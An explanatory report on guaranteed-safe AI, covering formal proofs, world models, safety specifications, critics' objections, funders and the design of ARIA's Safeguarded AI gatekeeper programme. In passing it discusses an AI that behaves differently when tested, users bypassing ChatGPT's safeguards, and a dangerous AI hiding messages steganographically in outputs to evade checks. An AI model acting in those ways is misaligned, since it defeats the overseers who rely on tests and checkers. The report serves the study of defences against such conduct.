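# Who pays for provably safe AI: philanthropy and the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

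## What guaranteed-safe AI means and who funds it

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach to AI safety in which developers support the claim that a system is safe with a mathematical guarantee that outsiders can check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the approach. The position paper, whose seventeen authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, groups together several existing research agendas. These draw on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or system meets a precisely stated specification. Engineers already use formal verification on processors, aircraft controllers and operating-system kernels, but researchers dispute whether it can work for AI systems that act in the open world. The largest dedicated funder identified so far is a British state agency, the Advanced Research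 and Invention Agency (ARIA).

### Testing and proof

Developers mostly check AI models by testing them. Testers question a model or deliberately try to make it misbehave ("red-teaming"), and the developer fixes the problems they find. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this useful but insufficient. Testers can miss failures, as happened with ChatGPT, which went through months of evaluation before users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also apply only to conditions like those of the test. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only on similar roads among similar drivers. People may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. If a system could recognise a test and behave differently during it, developers could not infer its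 failure rate in use from its test results at all.

A formal proof covers every case within the scope of its statement, including cases nobody thought to try. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, described how Kim Morrison, an engineer on the Lean team, had the general-purpose AI model Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. Claude also proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than about a gigabyte, at any compression level, gives back the original, which no practical number of test files could establish.

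Proofs of this sort can run to thousands of small steps, too many for a human reader to check reliably, so people write them in a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step. In Lean, the user states a theorem in a formal language and builds the proof with "tactics", small programs that fill in the routine steps. Each tactic has to output a proof in Lean's core logic, which goes to a small program called the kernel. According to the Lean manual, the kernel "does nothing other than check proof terms". A correct kernel will reject an invalid proof even if a faulty tactic produced it.

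The same arrangement lets people use proofs from a source they do not trust, such as an AI model. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but checking a finished one, called a proof certificate, is routine. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to a needle in a haystack, which is harder to find than to confirm as a needle. They add that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough for a checker. Much of the hope for guaranteed-safe AI rests on having AI search for proofs and a small trusted program check them.

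A valid proof is still worthless if it proves the wrong statement, so the Lean manual separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. Where the stakes are high, it recommends that a person write the statement out separately and run a tool called comparator to confirm that the proof establishes exactly that statement. The proof checker can also have bugs. The release notes of Lean (2026) record a fix on 28 July for a kernel flaw that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, even with comparator in use. The software around a verified program can have bugs too. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing the verified zlib with large numbers of automatically generated inputs in April 2026 and finding a buffer overflow, a classic security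 flaw, in Lean's runtime. The theorem did not cover the runtime, which is the supporting code that runs Lean programs.

### World model, safety specification, verifier

The zlib theorem covers only input and output data. Safety claims about AI usually concern what the output leads to, such as whether a person gets hurt or the power stays on. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore build their definition from three components.

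The world model is a mathematical description of the environment in which the AI system acts. It has to predict what would happen if the system produced a given output, in only as much detail as the safety question requires. For an AI system that translates code between programming languages, the world model may consist of just limits on the program's inputs and a list of what an attacker can do. For one that designs interventions in the climate, it has to describe the dynamics of the climate. The model can contain probabilities where modellers know the odds, and a set of possibilities where they don't, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. The guarantee must then cover every possibility in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as Knightian uncertainty, because nobody has a model of people that is both accurate and readable.

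The safety specification is a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, sometimes with a bound on the probability of harm. Engineers routinely write such statements for robots that must avoid collisions, but writing one for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable proxy for harm may be accurate in ordinary conditions but become inaccurate once a capable system optimises against it. The specification also includes a political choice about how much risk is tolerable, which Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave to collective deliberation.

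The verifier produces the guarantee that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. The strongest guarantee is a proof. Weaker guarantees include a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches the right answer as computation increases. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at 1, and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong.

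In the formal definition, a policy π is a rule that takes past observations and actions and gives a probability distribution over next actions. The world model m gives, for each state and action, the set of probability distributions over what may follow. The specification ψ assigns every pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier V computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result falls within a permissible set.

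### A temperature controller

A small example shows how the parts fit together. A room must never get hotter than 30 degrees. At each time step its temperature x changes by a control u, which is the heating or cooling that the controller applies, and by a disturbance w, which stands for weather, open doors and everything else:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ 0.5.

The controller sets u = −1 whenever x is above 28. Otherwise it may choose any u up to +1. The equation and the bound on w are the world model, "x ≤ 30 at every step" is the specification, and the controller's rule is the policy.

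The proof is by induction. Suppose x is at most 30 now. If x is above 28, the controller cools, and the next temperature is at most 30 − 1 + 0.5 = 29.5. If x is 28 or below, the next temperature is at most 28 + 1 + 0.5 = 29.5. Both results are below 30, so a room that starts at or below 30 degrees stays there at every later step, whatever disturbances occur within the bound. A proof assistant could check this proof instantly.

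If the true disturbance reaches 2.5, perhaps because of a heatwave that nobody modelled, the room can go from 28 degrees to 28 + 1 + 2.5 = 31.5 in a single step. If the heatwave lasts, cooling by 1 against a disturbance of 2.5 makes the room 1.5 degrees hotter at each further step. The induction contains no mistake, but the proof relies on a false premise about how large the disturbance can be.

The same argument holds for any bound on w up to 1, which leaves room to assume a larger disturbance than the records show, as a cautious modeller would. A monitor can also calculate w after each step, since it equals x(t+1) − x(t) − u(t), and hand over to a backup system once w passes 0.5. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring. It helps if the disturbance grows gradually, but if w jumps straight to 2.5, the room may pass 30 degrees before the monitor detects the change.

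A guarantee can also account for uncertainty about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only about 37% over 1,000, so guarantees over many steps need very accurate models.

Proofs about real systems also depend on assumptions. The operating-system kernel seL4 has one of the most thorough correctness proofs in existence, and its developers list what that proof takes for granted in *What the Proofs Assume*. The assumptions include that about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct, that the hardware behaves as the model predicts, and that no misbehaving device can write to memory directly. One assumption is known to be false. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that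 the hardware model includes every channel through which they could, but the model omits timing, so the proof does not cover an attacker who measures how long operations take. The developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions, and much less about the proof checker.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the general worry by arguing that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world, and that building a world model at least puts those beliefs in writing, where others can challenge them. This is a fair point about transparency, but writing the beliefs down does not make them true, and an AI system with a wide field of action requires a great many of them.

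### What a funder can pay for

The term "guarantees for AI" covers three quite different products, and a grant for one does little to produce the others. The temperature controller can illustrate each.

Suppose a trained neural network chooses u. A proof about the network would show that it outputs −1 for every temperature between 28 and 30, not just for those somebody tried. Researchers have built tools for such proofs and compare them in a yearly contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest round, in which the organisers ran all the tools on standard hardware, with networks and properties in standard formats, to compare their speed and the scale they can handle. A typical property is that an image classifier keeps its answer when the image changes slightly. Such proofs are attractive because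 they concern the AI system itself, but they require somebody to state the desired behaviour in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. That is feasible for a temperature and a control signal but very hard when the goal is to stop a chatbot from giving harmful advice.

An AI model could instead write the controller as a short program, and the proof would then concern only that program. The guarantee would hold even if the model were enormous, opaque and unreliable, because a program that fails the check is rejected. The zlib theorem is of this type. So is "vericoding", in which a language model receives a formal specification and must return code with a proof that the code meets it. In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues reported in *A benchmark for vericoding* that they had tried off-the-shelf models on 12,504 specifications and found success rates of 27% in Lean, 44% in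 Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification. On the narrower task of Dafny verification alone, the rate had risen from 68% to 96% within a year.

ARIA now mainly funds guarantees about what AI produces. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann lists code, chip designs, cryptographic components, scientific models and control systems as products that should carry such guarantees. The distinction between guaranteeing an AI's product and guaranteeing an AI is less clear when the product is itself a neural network, such as one that controls a power grid. For these cases Ammann favours "neural certificates", in which a second network learns a mathematical function whose existence implies that the controlled system stays safe, and a small trusted checker confirms that the function has the required properties. Guarantees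 about products don't cover whatever else the AI model does, such as talking to people or taking actions that don't pass through the checker.

Computational learning theory, the mathematical study of learning algorithms, offers a different kind of guarantee. It can show that under stated conditions an algorithm will reach a given level of performance with at least a given probability. If the controller learned its behaviour from examples, a theorem might establish that it picks the wrong action for at most 1% of temperatures drawn from the same source as its training data. That would be a meaningful result, and better theory of how networks generalise could make test results far more informative. But the 1% is an average, so it doesn't rule out a wrong action at 30 degrees, where heating by 1 instead of cooling can take the room to 31.5 even with the disturbance inside its bound. Dalrymple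 and colleagues note that learning theory usually deals with narrow measures of performance, while they want assurances about safety in open-ended settings. A funder of this work pays for understanding that may later support a safety argument, and seldom for a certificate for a particular system.

### The main funders

ARIA, an independent public body for high-risk, high-reward research, was legally established on 25 January 2023, according to the UK government's *Research agency supporting high risk, high reward research formally established*. Its programme on guaranteed-safe AI, worth £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, funds open-source tools that AI agents can use to model and verify critical systems, as well as applications of those tools.

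Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded AI safety since 2015, renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports having helped the couple give away more than $4 billion.

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit with more than twenty staff. Its *About us* page gives its mission as steering transformative technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. The institute is funded largely by an endowment from a 2021 gift by the programmer Vitalik Buterin. Its *Finances* page lists spending of about $17 million in 2024, of which 49%, a little over $8 million, went to other organisations as grants.

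## Arguments for and against safety by proof

*Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that mathematical proof is the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote it with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Both later co-wrote the more moderate position paper with Dalrymple and colleagues. Several of the critics like formal verification and use it themselves. Most of their objections concern the world model and the safety specification, and only a few concern the proof.

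### The proponents' argument

Tegmark and Omohundro reason like computer security specialists. They expect AI systems to hack at least as well as the best human hackers, so an AI attacker will probably find any flaw that testers missed. A proof covers every case within its scope, and even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible.

The traditional obstacle is that finding proofs takes so much work. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. With 50 symbols to choose from, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100. By contrast, a checker for the proof language Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. AI has already mastered Go and chess, which also involve searching through exponentially many possibilities. If it can find proofs too, even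 a dishonest AI could supply them, because the checker would reject invalid ones.

In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI discovers an algorithm, writes it as code and proves that the code meets a specification, which people control with AI's help. The finished code would mostly not be a neural network, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify. The code would come with its proof, and special hardware would not run any code without one. Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. Without proofs of safety, the design software would not output the virus, the DNA synthesiser would not make it and the drones would not fly. This requires a worldwide hardware standard as well as proofs, so the plan is at least as much political as technical.

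Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Bridge builders didn't use machine-checked proof, so the comparison is a better argument for quantitative engineering in general. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, more specifically, that developers could reuse a world model and a specification for many AI systems, which would spread the cost, and that parties who distrust each other could each check the same certificate, much as states check compliance with nuclear treaties. Dalrymple and colleagues want this work to go on alongside testing.

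*Provably Safe AI* (2024), by Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, another co-author of the position paper, dealt more with the near term. They expected AI-assisted attacks on power grids, banks and communications. They advised preparing specifications and formal models immediately, because future tools might produce in an afternoon a verified system that would take a team a year in 2024. They reported that many researchers in the field thought AI was about two years from proving theorems at PhD level. AI has met that forecast. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) lists recent machine-checked work that includes a new bound, obtained by an AI system on its own, on a long-standing problem about the zeta function. Goldhaber and Omohundro also sketched a hopeful scenario for 2025 in which verified replacements rapidly rid the world's software of vulnerabilities. That has not happened.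 According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), verification remains rare in production systems.

### Models of the physical world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the threats from AI arise in the physical world. His example is the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified that bugs in the lander's own software would not make it fail. Their proof did not cover the descent or a short circuit in the computer. About half of Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the chance of failure only from about 50% to about 40%.

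Dickson thinks adequate models are a long way off for the threats that worry people most. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a virus in a human body over years. In 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require knowing its initial state, and a multi-year effort at Google had mapped only about a millionth of one brain. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at the AI developer Anthropic but spoke for himself, made a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality.

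Nora Ammann, a co-author of the position paper and of ARIA's later programme thesis, answered both men in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a model need not be exact if it is a "sound overapproximation", which allows everything that can really happen, plus some things that can't. A model which implies that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature, and it doesn't need a complete description of the starting state. Ammann would show that a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and finding no pair that lets the virus into a cell. Each check would model only a tiny patch of cell membrane.

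This would produce false alarms, including for some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that the full scheme is beyond present capabilities. A more serious problem is that the method is sound only if the model includes every route to harm. Dickson mentions that someone could insert DNA directly into a human cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, so the DNA would need no viral protein to get in. Experiments can support the claim that the model covers every route, but no proof assistant can check it, because it is a claim about biology.

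Dalrymple and colleagues avoid most of the biology with a narrower proposal, which is to build DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A computer can compare each order with a list of sequences, and engineers can prove that it does so correctly. Biologists still have to draw up the list, and a list of forbidden sequences will not contain a pathogen that nobody has thought of. But the proposal is feasible, and a commenter on Dickson's essay was partly right to complain that he had attacked a much harder one.

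Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But this doesn't show that a model good enough for a safety proof is possible, because that model must cover every such plan, and an attacker's only has to be good enough for one. Also, a good predictor inside a neural network is not a model that people can inspect.

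Dickson in turn overstates what most proponents promise. He says they expect failure rates of 0%, but a specification may allow a stated probability of harm, as Martinez Suñe pointed out in reply. A critic of Ammann's post called the idea of useful sound approximations "risible". The same critic thought runtime monitoring was an excellent idea, but wrongly considered it pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. A monitor helps to check whether the model behind the guarantee still fits reality.

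Even some people who are very worried about AI don't want to wait for proofs. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers no. It argues that proving a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because the people writing the proof may be wrong about how the world works.

Ammann's reply succeeds for AI outputs in fields with well-understood dynamics, such as the control of power grids. It is stronger for software, where the world model may be little more than a list of permitted inputs. It doesn't yet succeed for biology in general. It also doesn't make proofs about neural networks easier, since these need the same world model plus an analysis of the network.

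### Models of people

People are harder to model than cell membranes. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot that must not spread misinformation. Its developer cannot know whether a reader will post an answer on social media, use it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. Even a true statement can mislead when somebody repeats it out of context.

Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behaviour as unknown and prove safety for every reaction the model allows. This works well for a login system, because nothing a user does should open it without the right credentials. But it would rule out nearly every answer a chatbot could give, since almost any answer could provoke a harmful reaction. If the developer narrows the range of reactions to avoid this, the proof depends on a psychological theory that nobody has.

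Ammann concedes much of this. She does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, although a model can sometimes cover large numbers of people whose differences average out. Yet she also aims the approach at AI systems that could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter on her post asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The commenter also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if the plan was to confine such systems to tasks with formally verifiable answers.

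Ammann's best answer is to restrict what the AI can communicate. A dangerous AI might hide a message or a harmful effect inside a harmless-looking solution, which is called steganography. Ammann would require a proof that the solution is correct and that no other solution is. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 solutions are acceptable, the choice among them can convey ten bits. A long program has so many correct versions that choosing one could encode a whole message. For such cases, Ammann suggests an upper limit on the hidden information instead of a proof of uniqueness.

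This protects people from some AI outputs by excluding conversation from them. None of these replies makes proofs about conversation feasible, whether the proof concerns the network or its answers.

### Specifications that leave something out

Even with a perfect world model, developers can prove the wrong property. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post who had worked in cryptography recalled that cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and later find an error in the proof or in their definition of security. They have had decades of practice with much simpler concepts than the safety of an AI system. Proof assistants can catch most errors in proofs, but not bad definitions. Hatfield-Dodds challenged proponents to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the biologist Kevin Esvelt's research.

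Ammann replies that a specification only has to capture the states that the system must not enter, not everything people value. She also describes a design, the black-box simplex architecture, that spares engineers from having to prove that an advanced controller is safe in the long run. The advanced controller runs the system while a simpler, more cautious one stands by. At each step, a checker works out whether the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety if the advanced one continued for another two steps. If it could not, the cautious controller takes over. The design does need a reliable backup, which a power grid may have, but no comparable backup can take back advice that a chatbot has already given.

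AI can help write specifications, for example by finding surprising cases that a draft would permit. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI was likely to help with proofs, but doubted that it would transform modelling and specification until it was superintelligent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents built on language models, partly supports him. It finds that when software translates ordinary language into formal specifications, the results are mostly well formed but often wrong in meaning, and a proof based on a specification with the wrong meaning gives false assurance.

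The best remedy is for people to read the specification, which they can do if it is short. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes a person checking the short, readable part of an argument while a formal system checks the long, mechanical part. Amazon Web Services already uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. This remedy is convincing for AI-written programs of this kind, whose purpose fits into a few definitions. However, *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) stresses that proofs about software give no assurance that the specification matches the world. Nobody has written a short specification for a neural network that is supposed to be helpful and harmless to the general public.

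### A wager on an unpickable lock

One of these disputes led to a bet. Among the projects that Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds had declined to co-author the position paper because he disagreed with many of its central claims. He called the lock a compact test of the overall approach, and predicted that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. Omohundro said he was not into betting. Goldhaber accepted, and staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. They agreed on these terms in the comments under the post:

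- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design that rules out mechanical picking, or if fewer than three consistent copies of the lock exist. He also wins if somebody picks it.
- Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock and failed, for instance in an open challenge at the hacking conference Defcon.
- If it is unclear whether production happened, or if nobody makes a credible attempt on the lock, each gives half his stake to a charity they both accept.

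The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and attackers get to study it in advance. A member of the team that runs the forum LessWrong agreed to settle disputes.

Goldhaber had expected at least one relevant physical project to start within six months. When none did, he put his chances of winning below 10% but did not concede. Leaving aside a neutral result, he breaks even on these stakes with a one in eleven chance of winning, or about 9%. In early December 2026 the first deadline was still a few weeks away, and the thread records no outcome.

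If Goldhaber loses because nobody built the lock, the result will be better evidence of how much money and effort was available than of whether proofs can cover physical devices. In the discussion of the terms, one commenter asked whether an electronic device in the shape of a key, with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts, would count as a pick. Omohundro answered that any claim of security is relative to a stated class of attackers. He also suggested a lock in which one part reads the key and a separate part checks it, so that an attacker can learn nothing about the correct key from the part within reach. The designers would have to define picking before they could prove anything, and the value of the proof would depend heavily on that definition.

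### The size of neural networks

Hatfield-Dodds considers it infeasible to verify neural networks themselves. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also store these parameters as rounded numbers, so a proof that treats them as exact may not apply to the program that actually runs.

Omohundro and another commenter discussed the difficulty under the same post. A simple way to verify a calculation is to compute, for each value in it, an interval guaranteed to contain that value. Take x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a tool that handles the two terms separately gives an interval from 0 − 1 to 1 − 0, or −1 to 1. The excess compounds over many steps. Suppose a network repeatedly replaces x with x − x/2. The true range halves each time, so a range of width 1 shrinks to about 0.001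 after ten steps. The simple method multiplies the width by 1.5 each time, giving a final width of about 58, which is a correct bound but too wide to be useful.

Better methods track how values depend on one another, or split the inputs into smaller ranges. Splitting takes little computation with one input, but 100 inputs with ten ranges each give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Specialised tools can verify properties of smaller networks, as the yearly competition described by Ladner and colleagues shows. The commenter expected interval bounds to be meaningless for a language model with 405 billion parameters. Omohundro largely conceded this, accepting that bounding the behaviour of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, may not be fruitful. He would instead have the network write a program or a simple controller together with a proof, and would not let it act in dangerous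 settings without that proof.

Tegmark hopes to extract what a network has learned. In a December 2023 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, he described a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned its algorithm into Python code, and his team then proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. In a later talk with the same title, Tegmark (2025) conjectured that people can extract a larger share of a network's knowledge the more intelligent the network is. If so, more capable AI would be easier to control. But programmers could already write a program for addition, so the example is weak evidence about abilities that nobody has ever written a program for, such as holding a conversation.

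The objection succeeds against proofs about large networks, and leading proponents more or less accept it. Proofs about a network's outputs escape it.

### Whether developers would accept the cost

Proofs about outputs are useful only if developers can do without outputs that lack one. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doubts that it will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will keep using networks directly and someone will have to deal with the risks. The commenter who discussed intervals with Omohundro thought that requiring proofs for all potentially dangerous applications would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive".

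In theory, a checker that never approves an unsafe program must refuse some safe ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem of this kind for AI agents. The classic argument relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no method can determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes. For any program P, one can write a second program that runs P and then does something forbidden. The second program is safe exactly when P never finishes. If a rulebook could certify every safe program and no unsafe one, one could find out whether P ever finishes by running P while searching for a certificate that the second program is safe. Either P would finish or the search would find a certificate. This would work for every program, which Turing proved impossible, so no such rulebook exists.

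Developers can accept that because they need only one certified program for each task, and an AI model can rewrite a program until it is easy to verify. The practical losses are more troubling. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports a "verifier tax" in a study of agents that use tools to carry out transactions. Blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agents to complete their tasks safely. Two later benchmarks support this finding. Runtime monitoring is the only method in the survey that companies already use in production, and it gives guarantees only over one step or a short period.

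Hatfield-Dodds adds that restricting AI to being a tool is unstable. A user can ask the tool for the best next action, carry it out automatically and ask again, and this loop turns the tool into an agent. A checker that examines every action would still work, but only if the user cannot bypass it.

Outsiders also need to know that a certificate belongs to the system they are dealing with. Dickson points out that a customer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser cannot see whether the wiring matches the proof or whether someone has added a backdoor, and that a person using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell which system is at the other end. He expects such proofs to require intensive and continuous inspections. Ammann would use cryptographic authentication to tie the certificate to a particular system, but accepts that this requires trustworthy hardware. People who run a program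 on their own computers have little to worry about, because they can check the proof against the exact file. Some of the inspection costs remain for physical machines and remote services.

The cost of proofs has changed the most since these debates began. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to bring formal verification into the mainstream of software engineering. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* goes further and calls machine verification essential to productivity, because AI writes code faster than people can review it. The paper's evidence comes from one developer who specialises in formal methods, and it does not claim that others would have the same experience. Still, the reasoning is plausible for software, though it applies much less to hospitals or factories. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* lists reasons many industries are slow to fix even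 known flaws, including the regulation of medical devices, fear of litigation and the need for equipment to work with other companies' products.

Tegmark and Omohundro would use the law to deal with competition. Governments would require makers of powerful hardware to ensure that it runs only code with a proof, and in his 2023 talk Tegmark proposed banning AGI without quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans selling drugs without them. Such rules would put the same burden on every developer within a country. However, Goldhaber and Omohundro rejected a pause in AI development because China or other countries could gain an advantage by carrying on. Countries that refuse to adopt the hardware could gain an advantage in the same way.

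## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme as first designed

In February 2024 ARIA published the plan for Safeguarded AI, its programme on guaranteed-safe AI. David "davidad" Dalrymple, the first author of the position paper, wrote the plan and ran the programme. He is a software engineer who had worked at Twitter and co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, and ARIA credits him with five years' work on how mathematics could make AI trustworthy. In the plan, Dalrymple promised to demonstrate in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, that AI with a quantitative safety guarantee could perform better and more robustly than existing methods.

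### One director, a fixed budget and an end date

ARIA puts a programme director in charge of each programme. According to the thesis, a programme must pursue a capability that would change people's ideas of what is possible or valuable, could bring very large social and economic returns, and is unlikely to appear without ARIA. ARIA's *Introducing our R&D Creators + a deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024) describes the teams in a programme as a coordinated portfolio. ARIA also gives smaller, less structured "seed" grants for single speculative ideas. Its *Procurement Pipeline* (2024), a quarterly list of planned and signed contracts, lists plans for up to £5 million of seed grants in mathematics for safe AI, at no more than £500,000 each.

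Dalrymple had wide discretion. ARIA invited shortlisted theory applicants to meet him before the final selection, and teams that wanted to switch to a different problem had to discuss it with him first. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a forum post about the new thesis, predicted that he would grant between £10 million and £50 million over three years to pursue his own research agenda. By August 2024 the programme had £59 million to spend over four years.

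This arrangement suited a project with a low chance of success. Dalrymple wrote that very little research went into quantitative guarantees because people commonly considered them impossible or impractical. Reviewers who hold that view will probably reject a proposal for such research, but a single director can fund it despite their doubts. ARIA did not give this as its reason, but it fits the condition that a programme should be unlikely to succeed without the agency. The fixed budget also limited the possible loss, and the end date of December 2027 obliged the teams to show something that worked.

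The drawback is that one person's mistake can affect every part of a programme. ARIA had some protection against this. Public comments on the first version of the thesis persuaded Dalrymple to start the work on applications second instead of last. ARIA also paid in stages, planned to review the software teams after 12 months, and warned applicants for the largest award that it might fund nobody.

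### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple wanted to replace a sample of test questions with a statement that the probability of an unsafe outcome would stay below a set limit for every starting condition in an infinite family. His plan began with the frontier models of the day, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

AI models of roughly human ability would first help people write a world model and a safety specification. The models would draw on experts, scientific papers and data, and propose changes one at a time, which people would review as programmers review each other's code. A more powerful model, perhaps far beyond human ability, would then produce a controller for one task and search for a proof that the controller meets the specification. A formally verified checker would examine the proof certificate, and operators would deploy the controller only if the certificate was valid. The powerful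 model would stay in a secure facility. ARIA called the combination of world model, specification and AI components a "gatekeeper".

Dalrymple gave an example of a specification for such a controller:

P(the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000.

Evaluating the formula means running the world model twice with the same random events, once with the AI acting and once with it doing nothing. The AI is not responsible if a storm cuts off a hospital's power in both runs, but the harm counts if the hospital loses power only when the AI acts and a patient suffers. The formula is precise, but parts of it are debatable. An AI that always does nothing passes automatically, however much harm it could have prevented, and an accident with a million victims counts the same as an accident with one.

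The programme also had a strategic purpose. Ammann later summarised it as building a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers. Dalrymple modelled this as a game in which AI developers and governments decide whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees. Each will agree only if the restriction does not last too long or cost too much. He assumed that people currently expect 30 years of research, with safeguarded AI earning 3% of what unrestricted AI would. After a successful programme, they would expect 13 years and 6%. In the model, cooperation then becomes a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by abandoning it alone. These numbers are assumptions in a simplified model, and giving up 94% of the profit for 13 years is still a lot to ask of a company.

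### Theory

Dalrymple divided the work into scaffolding, machine learning and applications, each meant to refute a common objection. Scaffolding was meant to refute the claim that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. This strand began with theory, which ARIA funded first because most of the thesis depended on it.

The theory teams had to design a language in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. ARIA wanted it to cover many existing kinds of model, from the differential equations of physics to the diagrams engineers use for business processes, and to combine known odds with possibilities whose odds are unknown. A small change to a model should require only a small change to the proof. The language should also handle a neural network with 100 million parameters, which is large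 for a formal proof but small next to a language model. ARIA hoped the language would have an effect like that of Edgar Codd's 1970 theory of databases, which led to the query language SQL.

The intended result was a single definition as long as a dissertation. ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards and ended up with 22 projects. It planned to ask the teams twice a year, in confidence, how much they used one another's results. This gave mathematicians a good reason to cooperate, but a language that its designers like may still be of little use to engineers.

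One of the projects, *Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic*, led by Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham, illustrates what a certificate might contain. A supermartingale certificate gives every state of a system a score. Scores are never negative, every unsafe state scores at least 1, and from any safe state the average score after the next step is no higher than the current one. A gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and cannot borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100, since otherwise he would on average end up with more than he started with. For the same reason, a system that starts with a score of 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

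Take a room that becomes unsafe at 30 degrees. At each step its temperature x falls by one degree with probability 2/3 and rises by one degree with probability 1/3. Let the score be 2^(x−30), which equals 1 at 30 degrees. The average score after one step is

(2/3) × 2^(x−31) + (1/3) × 2^(x−29) = 2^(x−30),

exactly the same as before. At 20 degrees the score is 2^(−10), so a room that starts there has at most about a 0.1% chance of ever reaching 30 degrees, however long it runs. The bound still depends on the odds in the world model. If the temperature really rises with probability 0.4, the chance of reaching 30 degrees is about 1.7%, nearly 18 times the certified figure.

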